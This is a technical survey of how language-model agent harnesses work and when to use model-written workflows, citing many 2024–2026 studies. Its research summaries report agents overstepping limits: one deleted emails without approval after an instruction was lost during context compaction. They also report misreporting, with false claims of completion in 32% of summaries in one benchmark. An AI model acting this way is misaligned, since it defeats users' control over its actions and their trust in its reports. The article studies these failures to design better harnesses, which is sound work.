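# Harness design for language-model agents: workflows that models write at runtime, and the risks they add

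## What an agent harness does and who writes its control flow

An agent harness is the software around a language model that turns the model's output into actions. A language model alone takes in text, images or sound and returns text. It cannot open a file, run a test or retrieve last week's conversation. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) lists durable memory, code execution and current knowledge among the things other software has to supply. The harness runs the commands in the model's output, returns the results to the model and determines what goes into its next input. The model and harness together make an agent. Well-known harnesses include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, all of which programmers use to write and repair code.

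Every harness has a control flow, the rules that decide which step runs next, how often, and when work stops. For most of these products' short history, developers wrote some of those rules in advance and the model decided the rest as it worked. Since May 2026, a widely used product has also let the model write a program for the task at hand that starts and coordinates further model sessions. Such a program is a workflow, a definite arrangement of model calls, tool calls and ordinary code that carries out a task.

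### One turn of the loop

A harness is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this loop in OpenAI's harness, using the example of a user who wants a diagram added to a project's README file.

The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions to the model, descriptions of the tools it may request, a note on which folders it may write to and when it needs approval, any standing instructions for the project, the current directory, and finally the user's sentence. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is only text in an agreed format. Here the tool call is a request to run a command that prints the README, and the command has not run yet.

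Next the harness checks whether the command may run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes how Codex uses rule files to sort commands into allowed, forbidden and needing the user's approval. For instance, a rule can allow a command that only reports the state of the project's files. When a command would need the user's approval, a separate model session can review the exact action first, and the harness treats a timeout or a garbled verdict as a refusal.

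If the command passes, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The model's next tool call may make an edit, and the one after that may view the result. This continues until the model returns a message without a tool call, such as "I added a diagram", which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

The prompt grows with every pass, which causes most of the later problems. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in.

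### The parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which the newest source they had was from March. The smallest system, the research baseline Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. They sort their findings into seven subsystems. The table below divides them slightly differently and takes its examples from the study.

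| Part | Job | A small version | A large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Alternates model calls with actions | Mini-SWE-Agent: a plain repeat-until-done loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of events that allows replay and branching |
| Tools | Define what the model can request | Mini-SWE-Agent: a command line, nothing else | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
| Context management | Chooses what the model sees on each call | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history, however long | Gemini CLI: several stages of trimming and summarising |
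| Memory | Carries knowledge between sessions | Pi: nothing beyond the saved session | Codex: a background agent that merges notes from past sessions |
| Permissions | Separate what runs, what needs consent and what never runs | Pi: built-in tools run unconditionally | Codex: rules plus a reviewing model |
| Sandbox | Confines commands to certain files and network access | Aider: none | Codex: operating-system isolation on Linux, macOS and Windows |
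| Subagents | Take on parts of the work in separate sessions | Aider: none | Claude Code: subagents that can start their own subagents |
| Stopping rule | Ends the turn | Pi: the model requests no more tools | Hermes: a budget of 90 rounds, and a check that blocks an ending when code has changed without fresh evidence that it works |

An agent needs very little of this to complete a task. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report solving over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, which is similar to the figures reported for far larger harnesses. The figures come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they are consistent with the study's interpretation that most of the code in production harnesses goes into safety, recovery and the user interface.

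Model-written workflows consist largely of subagents, which are separate model sessions that each receive one part of the work and have their own context window. In Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation, cannot have a tool that its parent lacks, and returns only a summary. The material it reads therefore does not fill the parent's context window, but the parent receives only what the summary includes. Nine of the eleven systems support some form of subagent, one of them only through an extension.

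### "Agent = model + harness"

In March 2026, Trivedy, an engineer writing for the software company LangChain, defined an agent as a model plus a harness. By this definition, the harness is everything except the model, including the instructions, the tools and the code that starts subagents.

The word "harness" was already in use by 23 January 2026, when a post by Bolin applied it to the core of Codex. On 5 February, Hashimoto used "harness engineering" as the name of an activity in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), offering it as a personal label for a habit and wondering whether the industry had a better term. The habit was narrower than what the term now covers. Whenever an agent made a mistake, Hashimoto tried to prevent it from recurring by adding a line to the agent's instruction file or writing a small tool the agent could use to check itself. Twelve days later, Böckeler used the phrase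 as the title of a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, *Harness Engineering* (2026).

Sources disagree about who coined the term. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* credits Trivedy. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), credits Hashimoto and OpenAI. Barbaste and colleagues say that Hashimoto used the term first, in passing, and that Trivedy defined it, which fits the dates of the posts best.

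The formula is mainly useful as a warning that a result belongs to the model and harness together. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, gpt-5.4-mini, on a benchmark of long command-line tasks. The model completed 36.0% of them under a harness written in code, and 57.3% under Codex, which received that harness's policy rewritten in plain language as instructions. The gap probably overstates the effect of a typical harness change, because the code harness came from an automated search that used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a benchmark of desktop computer use, the equivalent swap barely changed the score (47.1% against 47.9%).

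The model and the harness in the formula are also not fully separate. Trivedy points out that companies train their models inside their own harnesses, so each adapts to the other. And when a model writes a program in the middle of a task to direct the rest of that task, the model's output serves as part of the harness.

### Where the plan can live

The owner of a web application with 50 routes might want to know which of them fail to check that the visitor has logged in. A route is a piece of code that answers requests to one address.

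The owner can ask an ordinary agent to do this. The agent lists the folder, opens the first file, notes what it finds and opens the next. The plan is text in the model's context, and the model decides what to do after each file. No code ensures that it reaches the fiftieth. The agent is free to change its approach partway through, for example if it finds in the seventh file that a shared component checks the login for a whole group of routes.

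Everything the agent reads stays in its context window. If each file is about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 50 files come to 200,000 tokens, and the harness may have to compact the conversation before the job is done. *A harness for every task* (2026) describes three failures that Anthropic's engineers associate with long work in one window. The model declares the job done too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It favours its own findings when it has to check them. It loses details of the original request as summaries replace the conversation, and can easily lose an instruction such as "don't touch this". The post gives examples of these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen with current models. Subagents take some of the work out of the window of the main agent, the one that received the request. The main agent still decides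 turn by turn which subagent to start next, and every result comes back to its context.

In a static workflow, the developer instead writes the plan in code beforehand. A short script lists the route files, opens a fresh model session for each with the same question, and collects the answers. A session may misjudge its file, but no session can end the work after 35 files, because the script controls the loop. But the developer has to foresee the cases. A script that looks for routes in one folder finds nothing in a project that declares them all in a single configuration file.

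Such code also goes out of date as models improve, because every component, as one Anthropic engineer wrote, "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own." The engineer had built a harness for producing whole applications, in which a planner agent wrote the specification, a generator built it one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested each stage and could fail it. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer removed the stages because the newer model could keep a long build coherent without them.

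The remaining option is to have the model write the script. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the manual for this feature in Claude Code, gives a small example of nearly this job. The user asks for a workflow that audits every route. The main agent writes a few lines of JavaScript, and a program called the runtime executes them and enforces the workflow's limits. The first line starts one subagent to list the route files. The next line starts a subagent for each file, a step known as fan-out, to look for missing login checks. The script stores the findings in its variables, and only the final answer enters the main agent's context.

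The owner gets the kind of loop a developer would write without having to involve one, and the model can look at the project before fitting the script to it. However, some turn-by-turn flexibility is lost, because once the script is running, a discovery in the seventh file doesn't change how the remaining 43 are handled unless the script provides for it.

The script also fails in different ways. In the manual's example, a subagent that fails permanently leaves an empty entry in the results, and the script's last line removes empty entries. If two of the 50 subagents fail, the script returns results for 48 routes without indicating that two are missing. A line comparing the two counts would catch this. The script also audits only the files on the first subagent's list, so any file missing from that list is never audited.

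These arrangements overlap. Codex has a built-in function that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file. Codex's developers wrote the loop, but the model chooses when to use it and on what data. In Claude Code, a user can save a model-written script that worked and run it again later. The saved script is then a static workflow, even though a model wrote it.

### The launch of dynamic workflows

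Anthropic released the feature as "dynamic workflows" on 28 May 2026, the date Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* gives for the launch post. It began as a research preview for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, according to the trade-press article *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows Take On the Tasks That Were Too Big*. Anthropic has since made it generally available. Researchers had built systems that generate workflows before this, but the launch brought the idea to a product that programmers already used.

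The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Jarred Sumner ported it using a series of dynamic workflows, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. The port came to roughly 750,000 lines, took eleven days from first commit to merge and passed 99.8% of the existing tests, but it was not yet in production when Anthropic published these figures.

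Others have adopted the design. Hermes now includes Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow*, a set of instructions presented as an answer to Claude Code's feature. According to the instructions, the feature is worth copying because it moves the plan, the loop and the partial results from the model's context into a script, not because of how many subagents it runs.

When a model writes the workflow script at runtime, reliability, oversight and evaluation all become harder than under the older arrangements. Developers can test a static workflow before anyone depends on it, but a script written for one task may run for the first time on the real job, and one bad line can spoil the work of every subagent it starts. People have to supervise the script before it runs or from a distance. Depending on the settings, Claude Code either shows the planned phases and offers the script for reading before a run, or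 starts without asking. The run can then involve up to 1,000 subagents, and according to Anthropic's manual, users can't give input partway through except to answer permission requests and similar prompts. Evaluation is harder because part of the harness changes with each task, whereas Pan and colleagues compared harnesses that stayed the same across tasks.

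## Deciding whether a task needs its own workflow

A model-written workflow often uses more tokens than an ordinary agent and adds a program that may contain mistakes. Anthropic's engineers still see a reason to use one, because long work in a single context window can fail in three ways, which they call agentic laziness (stopping early), self-preferential bias (favouring one's own results) and goal drift (losing parts of the request). In a workflow, the script keeps track of what remains, and each subagent has a short context and one narrow goal.

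Anthropic says these failures occur but hasn't measured them, though other researchers have measured early stopping and drift. Self-preference matters mostly for deciding who should check a result, and less for deciding whether to use more than one context.

### How often agents stop early or forget instructions

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments, such as finance and logistics, and tested five models on all of them. The tasks ranged in size from about 64,000 tokens to about a million, measured by the text that a correct solution exchanges with its tools. The models reached an average of 90.4% of the separate goals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest.

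In many of the failed runs on large tasks, the agent stopped early. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, the share that had met under a quarter of the goals and used less than half of the allowed tool calls rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest. Models varied widely on the largest tasks, where Grok 4.6 still met 73.4% of the goals and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 21.3%. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem on command-line tasks, where agents judged themselves finished and stopped with substantial time remaining.

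A loop in code would not prevent every early exit. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which plan pays for a walker, who can prescribe it and who supplies it. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent closed the case with required work still open. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% were false. Forgetting can't explain much of this, because the harness showed the model an up-to-date case file at every step. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The agents seem to have stopped mostly because they had not found the next step. A script can work through a list of steps only once it has the list, and finding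 the steps was the hard part of these cases.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) is more specific about drift than Anthropic's description. It describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later, and also as a new text that can change what seems settled or important. Summarizing can easily drop an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code", because the model can keep working without it.

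Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks and stated three rules against cheating only in the opening message. On average, the first summary of the conversation left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6.2% of the users' statements about what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their instructions on what to leave alone.

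For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test, task scores hardly changed however early the harness compacted the context. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but those files did not contain the rules. Drift therefore seems to harm compliance with the rules more than the finished product, and someone who checks only whether the program works will miss it.

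Losing an instruction during compaction can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was still in context.

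The same researchers tried a simpler remedy than a workflow. A small model reads only the user's messages, keeps a list of the constraints in them and attaches the list to every summary. The list retained over 90% of constraints in each of three test settings, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary summarisers, most of which were small open-weight models. Salle and colleagues used a similarly simple remedy for early stopping on one benchmark. Whenever the agent sent a message without a tool call, the harness replied with an instruction to take the next step.

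The problems are real and sometimes large, but none of these studies ran the same long task with and without a workflow, so we don't know how much of them a workflow removes. Salle and colleagues list the comparison with parallel subagents as future work. A workflow doesn't automatically remove drift, either. A subagent starts with the prompt the script gives it, so if the main agent leaves "don't touch the billing code" out of that prompt, all 50 subagents work without that instruction.

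### What splitting the work does on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several agents do better than one given the same total computation. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more. They tested each pairing of model and benchmark in five arrangements, for a total of 260 configurations.

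One arrangement was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without checking them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator agent divided the work and reviewed the results. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debated until they agreed. The hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with some direct communication between the other agents. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total budget, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

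The table gives the average score of the single agent and the relative change for the best and the worst of the four teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
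| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The two extremes differ in how well the tasks divide into independent parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. These findings did not depend on one another, and the orchestrator then combined them. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between agents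 then used up the budget needed to carry out the task.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents brings negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from a regression on all 260 configurations. Leaving its smaller terms aside, the equation puts the effect of adding agents at

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score in standardised units (0 is an average score and 1 is one standard deviation above it). The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

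The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 term was also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Workbench is a partial exception, since its single agents scored far above 45% and one kind of team still did slightly better. The general pattern is better supported. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. A high single-agent score is a good reason to expect little from a team, but a low score doesn't mean that a team will help much. Of the three benchmarks where single agents scored below 45%, only the financial one gained much from teams.

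The preprint by Kim and colleagues also gives an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records of the runs, how much extra work the failures between agents caused. They do not measure how many more tasks the teams failed. Counted by task, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. On average, for example, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2.

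The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Its abstract still includes the 260 configurations and the 94%. It also still reports that the regression equation explains about 37% of the variation in held-out data and identifies the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It omits the +80.8%, the −70.0%, the two amplification figures and the number 45. It keeps the threshold, describing it as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which fits the evidence better than the preprint's title did.

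These results apply only partly to model-written workflows. In all five architectures, the researchers fixed the roles and the pattern of messages before any task arrived. A model that writes a workflow can look at the task first and could leave a Minecraft recipe to one agent. The trials were also short, at 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, whereas Anthropic's three failures arise in work that fills a context window. The study therefore hardly tests Anthropic's argument, though it is strong evidence against the general belief that more agents are better. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's. If the rule still holds, newer models pass the threshold on more tasks, and fewer tasks gain from a team at equal cost.

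### One workflow for many requests, or a new one for each

A task that benefits from a workflow may not need a new one. Task-level generation makes one workflow for a family of tasks, and query-level generation makes a new one for every request. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a system of each kind. AFlow searches for one good workflow by testing candidates on practice questions. ScoreFlow uses a model trained to write a separate workflow for each question.

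| Benchmark | AFlow's best workflow, accuracy | AFlow's five best workflows, coverage | AFlow's best workflow run five times, coverage | ScoreFlow, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.30% | 93.87% | 92.45% | 91.48% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 99.24% | 100.00% | 99.24% | 98.91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.58% | 97.35% | 96.87% | 97.79% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 82.92% | 87.04% | 83.39% | 84.35% |

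Wang and colleagues conclude that a new workflow for each question is not always necessary, because five reusable ones together cover at least as many questions. Their evidence is the coverage columns, but coverage is a generous measure because it counts a question as solved if any of the five runs gets it right. A program that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would have 50% accuracy but about 97% coverage over five runs. To turn coverage into accuracy, a system would have to pick the right answer from the five without being told which it is. On MATH, the five workflows had an average accuracy of 79.84%, seven points below their joint coverage. A fairer test would compare this coverage with that of five ScoreFlow runs, which the table doesn't include. On GSM8K, even the coverage of five AFlow workflows is lower than ScoreFlow's accuracy.

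The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. When both methods are compared on accuracy, ScoreFlow leads by 1.2 points on DROP and GSM8K and by 1.4 on MATH, while AFlow leads by 0.3 on HumanEval. AFlow also leads by 0.7 and 0.1 points on two more benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested. AFlow's single reusable workflow therefore comes within 1.5 points of ScoreFlow's fresh ones on all six benchmarks and leads on three.

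Fresh workflows did not always take more tokens to produce than reusable ones. Wang and colleagues counted the tokens for training, generation and selection, leaving out the final runs. By this count, ScoreFlow used about two and a half times as many tokens as AFlow on GSM8K, but fewer than AFlow on two of the six benchmarks. The search for a reusable workflow can also use far fewer tokens with SCALE, the method Wang and colleagues propose. A model predicts how well each candidate will do, and the system then tries the candidate on only 1–3% of the practice questions. This cut AFlow's token use by 54% to 83%, with an average loss of 0.61 points.

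All of these benchmarks consist of short, similar questions with known answers, and experiments with another generator, DynaFlow, suggest that many such questions need no workflow at all. The study's findings apply to requests that recur in nearly the same form. Someone who has to port one large program has no practice set and no second program to port, so there is no reusable workflow to compare with a new one, and the study can't show whether a new one is worth generating.

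### A decision procedure

The evidence supports a short procedure. The earlier example of searching 50 web routes for missing login checks can illustrate it. The order of the steps matters because the first two take little effort and rule out many tasks.

1. Run a single agent first and check its answers. Record how many items it attempted and how many of those it got right, because the two failures need different remedies. If the agent attempts all 50 routes and judges them correctly, there is no need for a workflow. If it judges well but stops at 35, a loop in code is a direct remedy, though a firm instruction to continue may be enough. If it attempts everything and often judges wrongly, a better prompt or a stronger model is the first thing to try. Splitting the work may also help, but chiefly where the single agent's score is low and the task falls into independent parts. Kim and colleagues'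 45% can serve as a rough marker here, and only for the quality of the answers. An agent can be right about every route it opens and still leave 15 unopened.

2. Test whether the work separates. Write down the items and ask whether a subagent could finish one without knowing what another has found. Route files mostly pass this test. If a shared component checks the login for several of them, the script should find that component first and describe it to every subagent. Two agents changing the same code are a much worse case, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when a pair of them shares the work. If nobody can write the list in advance, as in the patient cases, one agent should explore until a list exists.

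3. Put a price on an error, separately for each kind. A missed route is expensive in a security review, and a line of code that compares the number of results with the number of files costs almost nothing. A broken prohibition calls for a different measure: the script should repeat the prohibition in every subagent's prompt, and where the harness can block the action outright, it should. For wrong answers, a second subagent can check the first. The check is worth its cost when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that a result is wrong, d is the share of wrong results that the checker catches, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that one result in 20 is wrong, the checker catches half of the wrong ones and a check costs 10 cents. Ignoring false alarms, checking pays once an undetected error costs more than four dollars.

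4. Estimate the tokens before starting. In the route audit, a checker that rereads every file doubles the 200,000 tokens of reading, before any instructions or reasoning. A trial on three files gives a better figure than guesswork. In Claude Code the user can then set a cap by stating a token budget in the request. Anthropic itself advises users to ask whether an ordinary coding task really needs more computation, and notes that most such tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers. If the estimate exceeds the losses from the third step, a single agent and a human check of its weakest answers will probably do.

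5. Ask whether the job will come back. For a single port or a single audit, a workflow that the model writes on the spot is the natural choice, since nobody will recover the cost of designing one by hand. A login audit that runs before every release is different. There the owner should save the script, run it on a few routes with known faults and reuse it, asking for a new one only when the project changes enough that the old script misses files.

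## Choosing how much of the control flow the model writes

Anyone who chooses a workflow must still decide how much of its control flow a model writes. The model can choose from a list of actions that a developer wrote, arrange ready-made parts, write a whole program, or take over the loop that calls it. It can do this long before a task arrives or during the task.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems by when they set a workflow's structure (before deployment, just before a run or during it) and by how much of that structure can change for a single request. The table applies both criteria to seven designs, ordered roughly by how much the model decides during a task.

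| Design | When the model shapes the control flow | What it decides | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a menu of tools | At every step | The next tool call, and when to stop | The loop and the tools |
| Workflow found by search | Before the real tasks arrive | The whole program, by trial and error | The program, once the search ends |
| Harness revised from past runs | Between batches of tasks | Edits to the harness | The harness during a task, and the test for accepting edits |
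| Plan built from set operators | Several times during a task | Which operators run next, and on what | The list of operators |
| Free-form program | Usually once, early in the task | Loops, branches, prompts and subagents | The script while it runs, and the runtime's limits |
| Recursive language model | At every turn | A new piece of program | The loop between turns |
| Self-programmed execution | At every turn | The program, including how the next turn begins | Only the software that executes the program |

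### A fixed loop with a menu of tools

Researchers often call the ordinary agent loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In this loop, the model has a lot of control over the order of the work but almost none over what happens between its turns. If the developer has not supplied a tool for asking the same question about each of 50 files, the model has to ask it 50 times.

### Workflows that a model finds by trial and error

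In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a model write complete agents and tested each one. They note that learned image features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and they expect the same to happen with agents.

In Hu and colleagues' algorithm, a "meta agent" writes each new agent as a Python function, inside a framework of under 100 lines that supplies basics such as a way to call a model. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice for novelty. The system scores the new agent on practice questions, lets the meta agent repair errors up to five times, and adds the agent to the archive. On a set of visual puzzles, later agents often reused a design from the third round that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. The researchers report gains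 over hand-designed agents of 13.6 points on a reading benchmark and 14.4% on a mathematics benchmark.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, thought that a flat archive made the search inefficient and replaced it with a tree. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and its branches are edited versions of it. The search changes only the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. It can draw on ready-made operators, such as one that reviews and revises an answer and one that combines several answers. It then repeats four steps:

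1. Select a workflow to improve, from among the best so far and the blank starting template. With n candidates, the chance of picking candidate i is

   0.2 × 1/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

   where sᵢ is the candidate's score and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate some chance, so the search can back out of a dead end. The second term favours high scores.
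2. Edit the workflow. A model reads the code, a log of its answers and the effects of earlier edits, and then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
3. Execute the new workflow five times on the practice questions and average the scores.
4. Record the score, the edit and whether it helped, so that later edits to the same workflow can take account of it.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop rising. Many edits fail. On school mathematics, accuracy fell when the model added a step that corrected answers without further reasoning. It fell again when the model had the workflow rephrase each problem and the rephrasing focused too much on discounts.

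With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the workflows that AFlow found averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks. Asking the model each question once, with no workflow, averaged 72.8%, and the best hand-designed method, which combines five answers, averaged 76.0%. ADAS averaged 67.2%, which is lower than using no workflow. The ADAS result comes from the AFlow paper, which presents a competing system, but it suggests that the benefit of automatic design depends heavily on how the search works.

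The search also tailors workflows to the model it uses. On short programming problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with a workflow found for it and 90.8% with one found for DeepSeek-V2.5.

This kind of search needs practice questions whose answers can be scored, and it costs money up front. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one 20-round run of AFlow cost about 44 US dollars. The search produces a static workflow, so the cost makes sense for recurring work. Newer systems loosen this restriction. *HierFlow* (2026), for example, runs a small tree search for each subtask while the task is under way.

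### Harnesses revised from the records of past runs

AFlow changes prompts and the connections between model calls. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite more of the harness, including what the harness stores, retrieves and shows to the model that does the work. For every harness tried so far, the agent has a folder with the code, the scores and the traces, which are full records of the prompts, tool calls and outputs in each run. The agent searches these folders with ordinary commands, proposes a new harness, and receives another folder of results. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

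The coding agent proposed better harnesses when it could read the raw traces. When it could see only code and scores, its median harness for text classification reached 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the runs raised this to 34.9%, while access to the raw traces raised it to 50.0%.

On test questions that the search had not used, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% across three classification datasets. It scored 7.7 points above ACE, the best hand-designed method, and used less than a quarter as much text in the context. The gain came from legal and medical questions, and the harness did slightly worse than ACE on chemistry. In a separate experiment, the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems, which raised scores on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Plain keyword search alone raised them by 3.4 points.

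The harness found for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The best hand-built harness that the search started from scored 74.7% and 33.7%. Lee and colleagues ran the search and the final test on the same 89 tasks, so the found harness's scores don't measure how well it would do on new command-line work. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check would miss subtler tuning to the benchmark.

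The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) restricts where edits can go. The harness consists of small components attached to eight fixed points in the loop, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns. Each point allows only certain changes. A component that runs before a tool call can alter the tool's input, for instance, but one at the end of a step can't alter anything. The model revises the harness in four stages, condensing the traces, planning changes, writing them and criticising them. An ordinary program then accepts or rejects the edit.

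This raised scores by an average of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Weak agents gained the most. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. On GAIA, a benchmark of mixed questions for general assistants, a single evolving harness stopped improving, apparently because edits that helped some tasks hurt others. Keeping several versions for different kinds of task restored the gains.

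Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, begin with only a starting point for the program, a way to call the model and a set of tools, with no strategy. The system runs tasks until it has collected a batch of failures. An optimiser model then rewrites the code to fix those failures together, but it may change only the functions that ran during them and add a few helper functions. The system accepts the new version only if it solves enough of the failed tasks and does no worse on a separate set of tasks. Otherwise, the system goes back to the last accepted version.

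The grown harnesses had the highest average success in five of six combinations of benchmark and model, and came within 0.7 points of the best in the sixth. They made 76.0% to 91.8% fewer model calls than an ordinary agent that chose each tool call itself. On a benchmark of website tasks, their success stayed at about 45% whether the model had 4 billion or 120 billion parameters, whereas the ordinary agent's success fell to 6.7% with the smallest model. The savings in model calls don't account for the optimiser's work, so they too depend on a steady supply of similar tasks.

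*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains reflect new abilities by giving each system many attempts at the same task. With one attempt at each legal question, the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, using a harness optimised with the Meta-Harness method, scored 16.05 points higher than the 120-billion-parameter version with a basic harness. With 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60% of the questions at least once and the smaller one 56%. The better harness had mostly made the smaller model succeed more often on questions it could already solve sometimes.

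There were exceptions where the harness controlled access to information. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic harness searched twice with essentially the same question and missed the relevant article in all 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly in 122. Both kinds of gain help someone who gets a single attempt, but only this kind makes new tasks solvable.

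A program written for one task usually has no such history. The Darwin Agent Team says that Claude Code's dynamic workflows, for example, work within a single session and don't learn from the traces of earlier ones.

### Plans built from set operators

In *DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model plans a single task in stages. A "designer" model reads a summary of the work so far and selects operators for the next stage from a fixed list of templates, each for one basic kind of step. It writes an instruction for each operator and specifies which earlier results that operator receives. An "executor" model carries out the stage, and the designer can then continue, try again, change direction or stop, depending on the outcome. DyFlow needs no written loops or branches, because the designer can get the same effect by planning another stage.

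Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks, using the small model Phi-4 to carry out the tasks each time. DyFlow averaged 61.45% and AFlow 57.50%, while Phi-4 averaged 53.44% when asked directly in a single prompt. ADAS averaged 52.99%, again slightly below the plain model. DyFlow's average fell to 56.48% when its designer had to plan everything in a single stage without feedback.

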